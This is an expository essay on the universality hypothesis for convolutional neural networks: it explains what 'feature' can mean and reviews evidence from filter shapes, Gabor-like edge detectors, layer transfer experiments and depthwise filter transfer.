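# Whether convolutional neural networks learn recurring visual features, and what "feature" must mean for that to be true

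## Convolutional networks and the claim that their features recur

A convolutional neural network is a program, used mostly to recognise images, that slides small grids of numbers over a picture, records how well each grid matches at each place, and repeats the operation on the results through many layers. Such networks came to dominate image recognition after 2012 and remain common, although a newer design, the transformer, has replaced them in some uses. The numbers in the grids come from training on labelled photographs rather than from a programmer, yet people who have examined trained networks keep reporting much the same features: edges near the input, then curves and textures, then parts of objects such as eyes and wheels.

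Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same set of features. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what counts as a "feature", since researchers use the word for several different things inside a network and some outside it. This section first describes how convolutional networks work, because most of those meanings refer to some part of that process.

### One convolution, worked by hand

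The small grid is a filter, or kernel, and its numbers are weights. Below is a 3 by 3 filter that responds to vertical edges, next to a patch of a greyscale image in which 1 is a dark pixel and 8 is a bright one.

```
 filter            patch
-1  0  1       1  1  1  8  8
-1  0  1       1  1  1  8  8
-1  0  1       1  1  1  8  8
```

The filter starts over the three leftmost columns of the patch, and its output there is the sum of nine products, each a weight times the pixel under it. The left column contributes −3, the middle column 0 and the right column 3, so the output is 0. When the filter moves one column to the right, its left column still contributes −3, but its right column now lies on bright pixels and contributes 24, so the output is 21. Moving it one more column gives 21 again. The output is therefore zero where the patch is uniform and large where dark meets bright. In symbols,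 the output at each position is $z = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}x_{ij}$, where $w$ is the filter and $x$ is the piece of image beneath it.

The same filter gives 0 for a horizontal edge, because the left and right pixels of every row are equal. A diagonal edge (rows 1 1 8, 1 8 8 and 8 8 8) gives 14, so the response falls off gradually as the edge tilts. An edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives −21. Most networks then apply a rectified linear function, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns that −21 into 0, so a network needs another filter with the signs reversed to detect these edges.

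Engineers used to design such filters themselves. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* gives as examples the Sobel-Feldman operators, a pair of edge filters much like the one above except that they give double weight to the middle row or column. Today networks mostly learn their filters from data. (Strictly speaking the operation is a cross-correlation, as another textbook chapter, *Convolutions for Images*, points out. A true convolution flips the filter first, which makes no practical difference when the weights are learned anyway.)

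### From filters to a class label

A convolutional layer applies many filters in parallel, and each filter's outputs form a map of the image, called a channel. Here, "unit" means one channel or, in the layers near the end that have no spatial map, one neuron. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image, or for a given place in it. A layer's representation of an image is the vector of all its activations.

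Layers become more powerful when stacked because later units can combine the outputs of earlier ones. Suppose one unit in the first layer responds to vertical edges and another to horizontal ones, each with an activation of 21 on a clean edge. A second-layer unit could add the vertical-edge activation just below its centre to the horizontal-edge activation just right of its centre, and then subtract 30. On a straight edge the result would be 21 − 30 = −9, which the rectifier sets to 0. On the upper left corner of a bright square it would be 42 − 30 = 12. The second-layer unit would therefore detect corners, using a larger area of the image than either first-layer unit.

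A step called pooling sits between some of the layers and typically keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. In the worked example, the three outputs 0, 21, 21 would pool to 21. If the edge moved one pixel to the right, the outputs would be 0, 0, 21, and the pooled value would still be 21. Pooling preserves the fact that a pattern is present while losing a little information about its position.

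*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network typical of its period. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 units, each with a 7 by 7 grid of weights for each of the three colour planes. Four more convolutional layers follow, and the last outputs 256 maps of 6 by 6 positions, or 9,216 numbers in total. Two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, then process these numbers. The final layer, the readout, turns the result into a probability for each possible label.

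Training sets the weights. The network receives an image and produces a score for every label, and an objective function measures how far those scores are from the right answer. The training procedure then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Zeiler and Fergus did this with batches of 128 images, over 70 passes through the whole collection, which took about 12 days on one graphics processor. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes to develop.

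Their images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the version from the 2012 ImageNet competition, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. That competition made convolutional networks famous when AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Much of what researchers believe about the insides of convolutional networks comes from networks trained on this one collection, so when two of them look alike, their shared training data may be part of the reason.

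### What "recurring" can mean

A visual pattern, such as the outline of a wheel, can appear in many images and at many positions within them. Convolutional networks are designed to exploit this. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning in *Nature*, explain that if a motif can appear in one part of an image, it can appear anywhere, so units at different locations can share the same weights. Sharing also greatly reduces the number of weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 image needs 10,000 weights, while a 5 by 5 filter needs 25 however large the image is. But we can't infer anything about what a network has learned from this repetition, because an untrained network with random weights also applies each of its filters at every position.

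The design of a convolutional network does not guarantee that features recur across networks. Suppose two networks start from different random weights, perhaps have different numbers of layers, and are trained separately on the same labelled images. A unit that responds to curves in one may have no counterpart in the other. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of very similar quality whatever their starting point, but similar quality means similar error rates, and two networks might classify the same photographs correctly using quite different intermediate units. One cannot simply compare the fortieth unit of one network with the fortieth of the other, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. To say that a feature recurs, one has to state a test of sameness and apply it.

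Recurrence across tasks and datasets is a stronger claim still, because the same feature must form in networks trained on different pictures or different labels, such as photographs of objects and photographs of places. This is easily confused with reusing a trained network. Zeiler and Fergus took the layers they had trained on ImageNet, put a new readout on top, and trained only the readout on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two smaller collections of object photographs. The result convincingly beat the best published systems of the time. This is good evidence that what the network learned from ImageNet is useful for other photographs, but no evidence that a network trained from scratch on the Caltech images would have formed the same units, because the experiment reused the ImageNet layers instead of training new ones.

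Universality is a claim about recurrence across networks and across tasks. Weight sharing over positions is common ground and nobody disputes it.

### Where the expectation came from

The idea that a visual system should contain edge detectors predates convolutional networks. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 single cells in the brains of forty anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A simple cell responds to a small part of the visual field, which straight boundaries divide into regions where light excites the cell and regions where light inhibits it. One variety has just one region of each kind and fires most when the line between light and dark falls exactly on the boundary. Shifting or rotating the edge slightly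 usually weakened the response greatly. The 3 by 3 filter above has the same layout, with inhibition on the left and excitation on the right.

The other 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called "complex", also responded best to lines or edges of a particular orientation but were far less sensitive to position. They suggested that each complex cell collects the output of several simple cells that respond to the same orientation at slightly different positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least one of them. They called this scheme "obviously tentative". Complex cells turned up in most of their 45 electrode penetrations, and so in several animals. This is a kind of recurrence, though the animals' brains share a genome and a developmental programme as well as a visual world.

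In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) simulated the scheme on a computer. The neocognitron alternates layers of "S-cells", which correspond to simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", which pool over neighbouring positions. Only the S-cells learn. All the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights, shifted in position, as in a modern convolutional layer. Fukushima trained the network without labels, presenting the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each at random positions. By the end, each digit excited a single cell in the last layer wherever it appeared. Fukushima also got the network to work with ten digits, but only by carefully adjusting the parameters and skilfully choosing how to present the patterns.

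Fukushima expected a network to use the same learned detectors for many patterns, because the more shapes it has to recognise, the more likely it is that two of them share a part, especially the small parts that matter near the input. This argument concerns reuse within one network, and he was cautious about whether a second network would learn the same parts. Beside a diagram of the detectors that a network might form for the letter A, he noted that it was only an example and that exactly the same detectors would not always form.

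By 2015 the layered picture had become the textbook account. LeCun and colleagues write that the first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and places, the second detects motifs made of edges, the third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. They attribute this to the structure of natural images, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. If that is right, there is some reason to expect universality, since any network that learns well from natural images would tend to develop similar layers.

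The pictures most people associate with this account come from Zeiler and Fergus. They took one strong activation at a time, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately backwards to see which pixels had caused it. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, or to printed text. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects, such as keyboards. These results fit the layered account only loosely, since textures have no obvious place in a progression from edges to parts, and they all come from a single design trained on a single dataset. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) also identifies a major limitation of such visualisations, which is that their interpretation is subjective and typically relies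 on visual inspection by the method's inventors. If the same few people describe the units of several networks by eye, their descriptions may agree partly because they use the same vocabulary.

### The claims of *Zoom In*

The explicit modern statement of universality comes from *Zoom In*, an essay that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2020. The essay makes three claims about neural networks, using examples from InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet.

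- **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer (often just one unit), and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- **Universality.** "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

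A circuit here is a few features in the network and the weights between them. In one of the essay's examples, a unit that detects cars takes its input from window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom, an arrangement that can be read from the weights. Universality in the full sense would therefore require a second network to have a car detector and also to build it from window and wheel detectors in a similar way.

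Either claim could be true without the other. A network's features might all be intelligible but found in no other network, or two networks might share many units that nobody has a name for. Evidence that a particular unit detects curves therefore supports the claim about features but is not evidence for or against universality.

Olah and colleagues call their claims "deliberately speculative". They model these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. One of Schwann's claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues think a strong claim can be worth stating even if it turns out to be wrong. Their evidence for universality, which they describe as anecdotal, is a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, that they noticed in several networks. They suspect that the hypothesis is true but leave open whether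 such low-level features are typical or exceptional.

How much researchers can reuse from studying one network depends on whether universality holds. Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and say they have still only begun to understand a single vision model. If universality holds in its strongest form, this work could contribute to what they call a "periodic table of visual features", which researchers would compile once and consult for every new network. If universality is mostly false, the catalogue would apply only to the network it was made from. They compare this second case to anatomy in a world where every species had an unrelated body plan, and biologists would hardly study anything but humans and a few domestic animals. Researchers would likewise concentrate on a few models that matter to society, and hope that these stop changing every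 year. Olah and colleagues think the study of circuits would survive even then, but with a much narrower scope.

They also allow for intermediate cases, where some findings carry over to the next network and researchers must work out the rest from scratch. The catalogue would then be useful only to someone who knows which entries carry over. Even if an edge filter reappeared in every network, that would be no reason to expect a dog-head detector four layers up to do the same.

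## What the word "feature" can mean

To find out whether a dog-head detector recurs in a second network, researchers must first decide what kind of thing to look for, and they have made different choices. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four objects inside a network that interpretability papers call features: single units, directions, entries in a large learned list of directions, and nodes of a circuit. Researchers in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, look for the hidden factors in the world that produced the data, which for a photograph might include the breed of the dog and the position of the lamp. Joshi and colleagues treat any subspace of a layer's representation as a feature, and leave it to further evidence whether that subspace means anything.

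### Definitions from interpretability research

In the broadest definition, from the glossary of Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In*, a feature is "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that assigns one number to each image. The average brightness of a photograph is a feature in this sense, and so is the number of sheep in it, whether or not any network computes either. *Zoom In* uses four narrower terms for the directions and units it studies.

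- A **meaningful** feature genuinely responds to a property that one can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. It may be noisy or imperfect.
- A **pure** feature responds to only one latent variable, that is, one underlying way in which images differ.
- A **polysemantic** feature responds to several unrelated latent variables. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.
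- A **universal** feature reliably forms across different models and tasks.

Some of these terms rest on judgement. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, and Olah and colleagues don't count it as polysemantic, because both are views of the same thing. That seems right, but it depends on a person's idea of which things are related. They also don't define "reliably" with a number, so it's unclear whether a detector that forms in seven networks out of ten is universal.

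In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions of a feature and find a problem with each. The first is again any function of the input. They object that this treats "cat", "car", cat + car and cat − car alike, although the first two seem to be features and the last two seem to be mixtures of features. The second is any concept that people can understand. But AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody understands yet, and they would want to call that a feature too. The third, which they prefer, is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a unit. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in a range of vision models above some minimum size. But if researchers have so far seen a property only in polysemantic units, they can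 only hope that a larger network would give it a unit of its own.

Elhage and colleagues admit that this last definition is "slightly circular" and say they are not overly attached to it. The circularity matters little in their paper, but it is a serious problem for the universality claim. If only the things that large networks reliably develop count as features, then features recur almost by definition. Someone who compared a hundred large networks and found nothing in common above the first layer would have to conclude that the upper layers contained no features, when the natural conclusion is that their features aren't universal. How much of a network's computation consists of features in this sense remains an open question. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the view that all of it does, and that a large enough catalogue of features would therefore completely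 describe the model.

A more recent definition can at least be tested on a single network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that deals mainly with language models, defines a feature as a geometric structure in a layer's activations, such as a direction or a curved surface, that meets two conditions. Its activation must predict the presence or expression of some concept, and it must be causally relevant to that concept. Experimenters can check the second condition by strengthening or suppressing the activation and looking for the matching change in the network's behaviour. The survey cautions that the structure someone finds may be only one of many that the network has for the same concept. Two research groups could therefore find different directions in the same network that are both genuine features for "dog". If the groups were studying two different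 networks, they might wrongly conclude from this that the networks differed.

### The kernel definition in learning theory

Learning theorists use the word for something more abstract. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. As *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) sets out, every kernel is an inner product,

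$$K(x, x') = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle,$$

where $\Phi$, the feature map, turns each input into a vector. A layer's representation is one such map. The kernel of that layer is then easy to compute: multiply each unit's activation on one image by its activation on the other, and add up the products.

Theorists mostly have in mind a map that uses the weights instead of the activations. For a network with output $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, the map is the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$. Each entry of the gradient corresponds to one weight and gives how much the output for image $x$ would change if that weight changed slightly. Two images are similar under the resulting "neural tangent kernel" when the same small adjustments to the weights would move the network's output on both. The book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes in a footnote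 that it uses "features" to mean the feature functions of kernel methods, not activations.

On this view, a network learns features if its kernel changes during training. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) contrasts kernel models, which learn only how to weight the outputs of a fixed map, with deep networks, which also adapt the map to the data. Oddly, this definition implies that an ordinary fully connected network with infinitely wide layers learns no features, however well it fits its training data. The neural tangent kernel of such a network stays constant during training, a known result that *A ZeNN architecture to avoid the Gaussian trap* (2025) starts from.

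In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) compare the two traditions and find that interpretability researchers generally lack a precise mathematical definition of a feature, while the theorists have a precise definition that is hard to interpret. This difficulty matters for universality because a kernel describes how a network compares images and isn't divided into detectors. One could measure how closely two networks' kernels agree, but that wouldn't show whether both networks detect curves. "Feature learning" in this sense is also defined by how a network changes from its own earlier state, so two networks could both learn features but learn quite different ones.

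### How the claim becomes trivial or false

Suppose any function of the input counts as a feature. To apply this definition to networks, we must also say when a layer contains a given feature, and the obvious answer leads to the following argument.

1. A layer contains a feature if one can compute that feature from the layer's activations.
2. Two layers keep the same information if, for every image, one can compute the activations of each from the activations of the other.
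3. Given two such layers, one can compute any feature of the first from the second, by recovering the first layer's activations and then applying the function to those.
4. The two layers therefore share every feature.

If a feature is anything that can be computed from a layer's activations, then two networks whose layers keep the same information share the same features. This is true, but it only restates the assumption in terms of features. It holds even for two untrained networks with random weights, if their layers are wide enough to preserve all the information in the image. Although neither network can tell a dog from a bus, their shared features would include a perfect dog detector, because whether an image contains a dog can in principle be computed from its pixels.

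"Feature" could also mean a particular numbered unit, such as unit 40 of the third layer. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping units 40 and 112, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output for any image. Under this definition, features needn't recur even in a reordered copy of the same network, so the universality claim is false regardless of what networks learn.

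Nobody defends either extreme, but a claim that features recur is not very informative until we know where it lies between them. The claim has to specify what is supposed to recur (a unit, a direction, a whole layer's kernel), which networks it covers (a single design trained from different random weights, or also other designs, datasets and tasks), and how sameness is tested, including how much of a difference the test ignores. Joshi and colleagues similarly want every claim in interpretability research to specify the exact quantity it is about, the manipulations that would measure it, and the "equivalence class", the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. If a test ignores the order of units, all copies of a network that differ only in that order belong to one equivalence class.

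One claim that meets the requirement is that for every unit in the third layer of one AlexNet, a second AlexNet, trained on the same images but starting from different random weights, has a third-layer unit whose activations correlate with the first unit's above 0.9 over a stated set of 10,000 photographs. This claim may well be false, but it can be tested.

### The same information in different units

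A small example shows how much depends on these decisions. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a toy task in which a network sorts pictures of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. Suppose that the four kinds are equally common and that one layer of network A has two units. Unit $a_1$ outputs 1 for red and −1 for blue, and $a_2$ outputs 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. Each has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, because half the cubes are red. The corresponding layer of network B also has two units:

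$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

| Object | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red egg | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blue cube | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Blue egg | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Someone who examined network A would report a colour detector and a shape detector. In network B they would find one unit that is high for red cubes and low for blue eggs, and another that is high for red eggs and low for blue cubes. All the units have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between $a_1$ and $b_1$ is the average of their product, $(1.41 + 0 + 0 + 1.41)/4 \approx 0.71$. The other three pairings give 0.71 or −0.71. The two layers would therefore have nothing in common according to a unit-by-unit test with a threshold of 0.9.

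But the two layers span the same space. The colour detector can be recovered from network B as $(b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the shape detector as $(b_1 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so a later layer can extract the same information equally simply in both networks. The layers' kernels are identical too. The similarity of a red cube to itself is 1 + 1 = 2 in network A and 2 + 0 = 2 in network B, and the networks also agree on every other pair of objects. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a reversible linear transformation to a representation and undoing it in the weights that follow produces an identical model. So both of A's features recur in B if features are directions, but neither does if features are units.

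The essay argues that one can legitimately describe a layer like B with either two property features or four object features. One could object that colour and shape are the real features and B merely contains mixtures of them, which is how Elhage and colleagues see cat + car, but the high end of $b_1$ is "red cube", an ordinary kind of object. If the experimenter has only twenty pictures, one can even describe the layer with twenty features, each standing for a single picture.

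Everything so far assumes that the layer has no rectifier. If each unit replaces its negative values with 0, network A still separates the four kinds of object, because the pairs of activations are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Network B no longer does, because it outputs (0, 0) for both blue cubes and blue eggs. To separate them it needs two more units with the signs reversed, which gives it one unit for each kind of object. Network A's colour detector is still a direction in this four-unit layer, the sum of the two red-object units divided by $\sqrt{2}$. But B's red-cube unit is not a direction in A's layer, because any weighted sum of A's two units that gives 0 for the other three kinds of object also gives 0 for red cubes, even with a constant added. A's units therefore recur in B as directions, but B's units do not recur in the same layer of A, so a comparison should report which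 network's units it looked for in the other. The rectifier is also the reason researchers look at single units. It acts on each unit separately, which makes the units special among all the possible directions, and Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a "privileged basis".

The score also depends on the pictures. If 80% of them show red cubes or blue eggs, in equal numbers, and the rest are split equally between the other two kinds, colour and shape have a correlation of 0.6. In the layers without rectifiers, the correlation between $a_1$ and $b_1$ then rises from 0.71 to 0.89, although the weights in both networks stay the same.

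### Fur and dogs

Photographs of the real world contain many such coincidences, and one of them poses a difficulty for Olah and colleagues' own claim. Earlier researchers had found that different networks can develop highly correlated units. But Olah and colleagues note that a unit that detects the texture of fur and a unit that detects the body of a dog could also be highly correlated, despite being importantly different features.

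Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 of furry dogs and 900 of vehicles and buildings. One network has a fur unit and another a dog unit, and each unit outputs 1 when it detects its target and 0 otherwise. The correlation between the two units' outputs is 1. If the experimenter adds 100 photographs of cats and fur rugs, the correlation falls to 0.67.

The rug could help separate the two units, but it isn't decisive by itself, because a real dog detector may respond somewhat to fur alone. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 assembles its dog heads from eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A hairless dog or a bronze statue of a dog is a better test, because the fur unit should stay near 0 while the dog unit responds. Cutting a photograph of a dog into small tiles and shuffling them is another test, because it keeps most of the fur intact but destroys the body. If a unit responds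 as strongly to the shuffled dog as to the whole one, it isn't detecting bodies. Most of these images are rare or absent in ordinary photo collections, so a test that uses only such collections will tend to miss the difference.

The definitions above handle this case with varying success. If a feature is a function of the input, the fur unit and the dog unit are different features if they respond differently to any possible image. That is correct here but too strict in general, since two good dog detectors will also disagree slightly on some image. If a meaningful feature is one that "genuinely" responds to a property, the answer depends on what "genuinely" means, which the glossary leaves open. Under the large-network definition, fur and dogs are presumably two features, because a big enough network would have a unit for each, but this definition can't be used to determine which of the two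 a particular unit in a smaller network detects.

I think Barez and colleagues' definition has the most trouble, even though it requires causal evidence. The fur unit perfectly predicts the presence of a dog on the 1,000 photographs, and raising its activation would probably make the network more likely to answer "dog". The unit therefore predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it, so it qualifies as a feature for "dog". A survey using this definition could report that every network has a dog feature when half of them have only learned to detect fur.

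Two units can be the same in their response, their cause or their use. They have the same *response* if their outputs match over some set of images, which is all a correlation measures. They have the same *cause* if the same property of the image makes them fire, so that adding or removing that property changes both outputs. They have the same *use* if later layers do the same thing with their outputs.

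Olah and colleagues drew on all three kinds of evidence to argue that InceptionV1's curve detectors really do detect curves. For response, they collected the photographs that activate each unit most strongly. For cause, they generated images that maximise a unit's activation, so that everything in the image is there because it made the unit fire, and they read from the weights how earlier line and curve detectors feed into the unit. For use, they checked which later units take input from the curve detectors and found detectors for circles, spirals and other curved things. They studied only one network, but one can run the same checks on a pair of units from two networks and compare the results.

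Use does not always accompany the other two. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) study networks that lose old skills when they learn new ones. For each feature, they distinguish the direction $\phi$ that encodes it from the weights $r$ that a later layer uses to extract it. If training on a new task rotates $\phi$ but not $r$, the information is still present in the layer, but the later layer extracts the wrong signal. Information can also be present without mattering much to the output. Joshi and colleagues describe such a case in BERT, a language model. A simple classifier could read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information that such classifiers exploit, BERT's language-modelling performance barely changed.

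Switching off the fur unit and the dog unit tests whether their networks use them in the same way. If the fur unit also feeds detectors for cats and bears, switching it off should make its network worse at recognising those animals, while switching off the dog unit should mostly make its network worse at recognising dogs. But requiring the same use is a strict criterion for networks trained on different tasks. A network trained to classify places may detect dogs just as well as one trained to classify breeds, but use the result only as weak evidence that the photograph shows a park.

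## Features as filter shapes

In the simplest reading, a feature is the pattern of weights in a filter. Anyone can compare two filters of the same size weight by weight without running either network, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of test images, which made the fur unit and the dog unit look identical. The recurrence claim is that separately trained networks learn filters of the same few shapes. The least disputed evidence for this claim comes from the first layer.

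### Edges and colour blobs in the first layer

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows the 96 filters in the first layer of AlexNet. These filters apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so each one can be displayed as a colour image of 11 by 11 pixels. Most were striped patches, at various angles and stripe widths, or blobs of colour. The network ran on two graphics processors, each of which held half the filters. One half came out mostly colourless and the other mostly coloured. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the initial random weights, although the processor that got the colours varied. This is an early, informal case of recurrence across separately trained networks.

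The striped patches resemble Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{u^2+\gamma^2 v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

Here $u = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$ and $v = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$ are the pixel coordinates rotated by an angle $\theta$, which sets the orientation of the stripes. The wavelength $\lambda$ sets their width, and the phase $\psi$ sets their position. The bell curve confines the filter to a small area, whose size depends on $\sigma$ and whose elongation depends on $\gamma$.

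The 3 by 3 vertical-edge filter worked through earlier is a crude Gabor filter. With $\theta = 0$, $\sigma = \gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 4$ and $\psi = -90°$, the formula gives −0.61, 0, 0.61 for the middle row and −0.37, 0, 0.37 for the rows above and below. These values have the same signs and zeros as the −1, 0, 1 filter, and the extra weight on the middle row resembles that of the Sobel-Feldman operator. If $\psi$ is changed to 0 and the middle row is extended to five pixels, the row becomes −0.14, 0, 1, 0, −0.14, which responds to a thin bright line.

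The statistics of photographs help explain why training produces such filters. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, except at edges, where brightness changes abruptly. An edge filter therefore outputs almost nothing over most of a photograph and a large value in a few places. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, wrote a program that rebuilt small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. The patterns became localised, oriented and specific to one scale, much like the simple cells Hubel and Wiesel had recorded in cats. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters*, got similar shapes by instead making the filters' outputs as statistically independent as possible.

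Neither program used labels, so edge filters seem to reflect photographs in general more than any particular classification task. One would expect them in almost any network that learns from photographs, and they are therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned to recognise.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved a related result about networks trained on random labels. The covariance matrix of a set of image patches records how each pair of pixels varies together, and its principal axes are the patterns along which the patches mainly vary. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the distribution of initial weights is the same in every direction, then after training the covariance of the first-layer weights has the same principal axes as the covariance of the inputs. The proof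 relies on symmetry, since only the covariance of the data distinguishes one direction from another and training cannot introduce a preference that the covariance lacks.

Real photographs aren't Gaussian, but Maennel and colleagues also found close alignment in experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. They found it with real labels as well as random ones, and they attribute this to a patch as small as 3 by 3 pixels being nearly independent of the label. Their result doesn't explain the Gabor shape, because it concerns the filters as a population, and the alignment is hard to see in any single filter.

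*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) reports that these filters had become so familiar that researchers whose networks learned anything else from natural images suspected badly chosen settings or a software bug. This could make the pattern look a little more regular than it is, since researchers are more likely to retrain a network with an odd first layer than to publish it.

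### Moving whole layers between networks

Deeper filters are harder to compare. Each has a separate grid of weights for every input channel, and the order of the channels is arbitrary, so the grids of two networks don't line up. Yosinski and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether a layer learned by one network was useful to another.

They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, put new layers with random weights on top, and trained only the new layers on B. If the resulting network classifies B's images as well as a network trained entirely on B, the copied layers are general, at least with respect to B. As a control, they did the same with the first $n$ layers of network B, to measure how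 much cutting the network and freezing its layers lowers accuracy even when the task stays the same.

A network trained entirely on one half reached 62.5% accuracy. Layers 1 and 2 transferred with almost no loss, layer 3 with a slight drop, and layers 4 to 7 with a larger one. But the control also lost accuracy when the cut came after layers 3 to 6, most of all after layers 4 and 5. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training and the new upper layers could not relearn that arrangement on their own. At layers 6 and 7 the control's accuracy had almost recovered but the transferred network's had not, so most of the loss there came from layers that had specialised in A.

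A random split puts similar classes on both sides. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, and each half gets six or seven of them. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 classes of man-made things on one side and 449 classes of natural things on the other. Transferring the first seven layers then lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Many researchers concluded from this that early layers are general and deep layers specialised. The transferred layers still worked much better than frozen random weights, which brought accuracy close to chance when used in three or more layers.

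Like Zeiler and Fergus's reuse of their ImageNet layers, this experiment measures usefulness, not recurrence. The control also shows that a poor result after transfer doesn't necessarily mean the layers were specialised.

### Moving only the spatial filters

An ordinary convolutional layer does two jobs at once. It combines neighbouring positions, and it combines channels. Many recent networks separate them. A depthwise filter $K_c$ slides over one channel $X_c$ only, and a mixing step then forms each output channel $Z_m$ as a weighted sum at every position:

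$$Y_c = K_c * X_c, \qquad Z_m = \sum_c W_{mc}\,Y_c$$

This makes the shapes of deep filters easy to inspect, because each channel has exactly one small grid. It also means that the filters contain a small share of the weights. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, has 7 by 7 depthwise filters. The last stage of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 768 channels, so a depthwise layer there has 49 × 768 = 37,632 spatial weights, while a mixing step from 768 channels to 768 has 589,824 weights. With one such mixing step, the filters would be 6% of the total. Their real share is smaller because each block has two mixing steps.

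In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) proposed that some sets of depthwise filters are general for visual data, and that networks tend to converge to them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. They repeated the split between man-made and natural classes with ConvNeXt Tiny. They trained one network on the man-made classes, copied its depthwise filters into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest of that network on the natural classes. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that had learned its own filters, and it did not trend downward as they copied deeper layers.

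Babaiee and colleagues also shuffled the copied filters at random across layers before freezing them, and the network still reached 86.2%. When they instead kept only the filters of the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network, it reached 86.9% again.

This result and the 2014 result may be compatible, because the two experiments transferred different parts of the network. Yosinski and colleagues moved whole layers, including the mixing of channels, while the ConvNeXt experiment moved only the spatial filters and let the new network learn its own mixing. If knowledge about particular classes lies mainly in the mixing, the deep layers of both networks could be equally specialised, and only the 2014 experiment would detect it.

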